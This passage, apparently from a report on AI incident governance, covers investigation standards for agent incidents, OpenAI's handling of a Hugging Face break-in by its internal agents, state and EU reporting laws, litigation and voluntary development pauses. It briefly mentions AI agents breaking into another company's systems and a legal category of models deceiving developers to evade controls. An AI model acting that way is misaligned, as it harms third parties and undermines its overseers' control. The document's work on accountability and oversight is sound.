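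METR wants investigators to establish what an agent was trying to achieve, how training produced its behaviour, and whether the planned repair would address the cause. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts first, after shorter investigations.

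The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this standard, because OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine. OpenAI also decided when the public would learn more. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, while executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, OpenAI said it would publish a report after finishing its own review.

Critics object that a company under investigation should not control the evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. There are good reasons to withhold parts of these records, which could contain passwords or methods of attack. An independent body could read the full records and publish a safer version, much as the Chemical Safety Board can investigate a factory without publishing everything it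 finds.

### Reporting laws and models used only inside a company

New laws make some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

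Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a duty to report incidents, an audit can reveal weak procedures before an accident.

These laws matter less if they apply only to released models, because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only after they have put a model on the market.

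California's law, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office. But most of the incidents it requires them to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured in the July break-in, so the duty to report it may depend on whether the agents' behaviour fits that exception.

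New York's lawmakers based much of their final version on California's, so it probably treats internal models similarly. In Illinois, much will depend on what auditors have to examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, they would have little to check about internal tests unless the framework covers those tests in detail.

Fifteen states have also told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Because the case concerns an internal test, a ruling could clarify what developers owe the public before they release anything.

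A lawsuit can lead to penalties that the Chemical Safety Board can't impose, but it is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. A company facing a large penalty has reason to admit as little as possible. A developer that expects every near miss it reports to be used as evidence against it may also record fewer near misses.

### Whether companies will stop voluntarily

Many people doubt that AI companies will stop when stopping helps a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. After OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Axios asked in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) whether the companies' financial ambitions would override their safety concerns.

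The pauses of 2026 disprove the strongest form of this claim. OpenAI accepted delays and large costs. Anthropic froze part of its training system before any public incident forced it to, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. However, most of the pauses were short or covered only part of a company's work, and no company is known to have lost its lead because of one.

Competition may allow short pauses but make long ones unlikely. Suppose a pause gives a company a safety benefit worth 3 units, but each week it loses 1 unit of advantage to a competitor that keeps working. The company gains 1 unit overall from a two-week pause but loses 3 from a six-week pause. If the competitor also pauses for six weeks, neither loses ground and each gains 3. Anthropic's longer delay suggests that real companies sometimes value safety more, or fear delay less, than this example assumes.

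Employees of the leading companies made a similar case for coordination in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but it did not ask for an immediate halt.

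SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their seniority makes the letter harder to dismiss as a staff protest, though they could also slow their own companies without waiting for the government.

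Three weeks later, OpenAI described its two-week pause as "pacing model development", and Pachocki told reporters that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate such decisions. At the end of August, Anthropic called on the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Verification matters because a company that pauses needs to know that its competitors have paused too. That autumn, senior scientists at both companies were still debating what a shared limit should measure.
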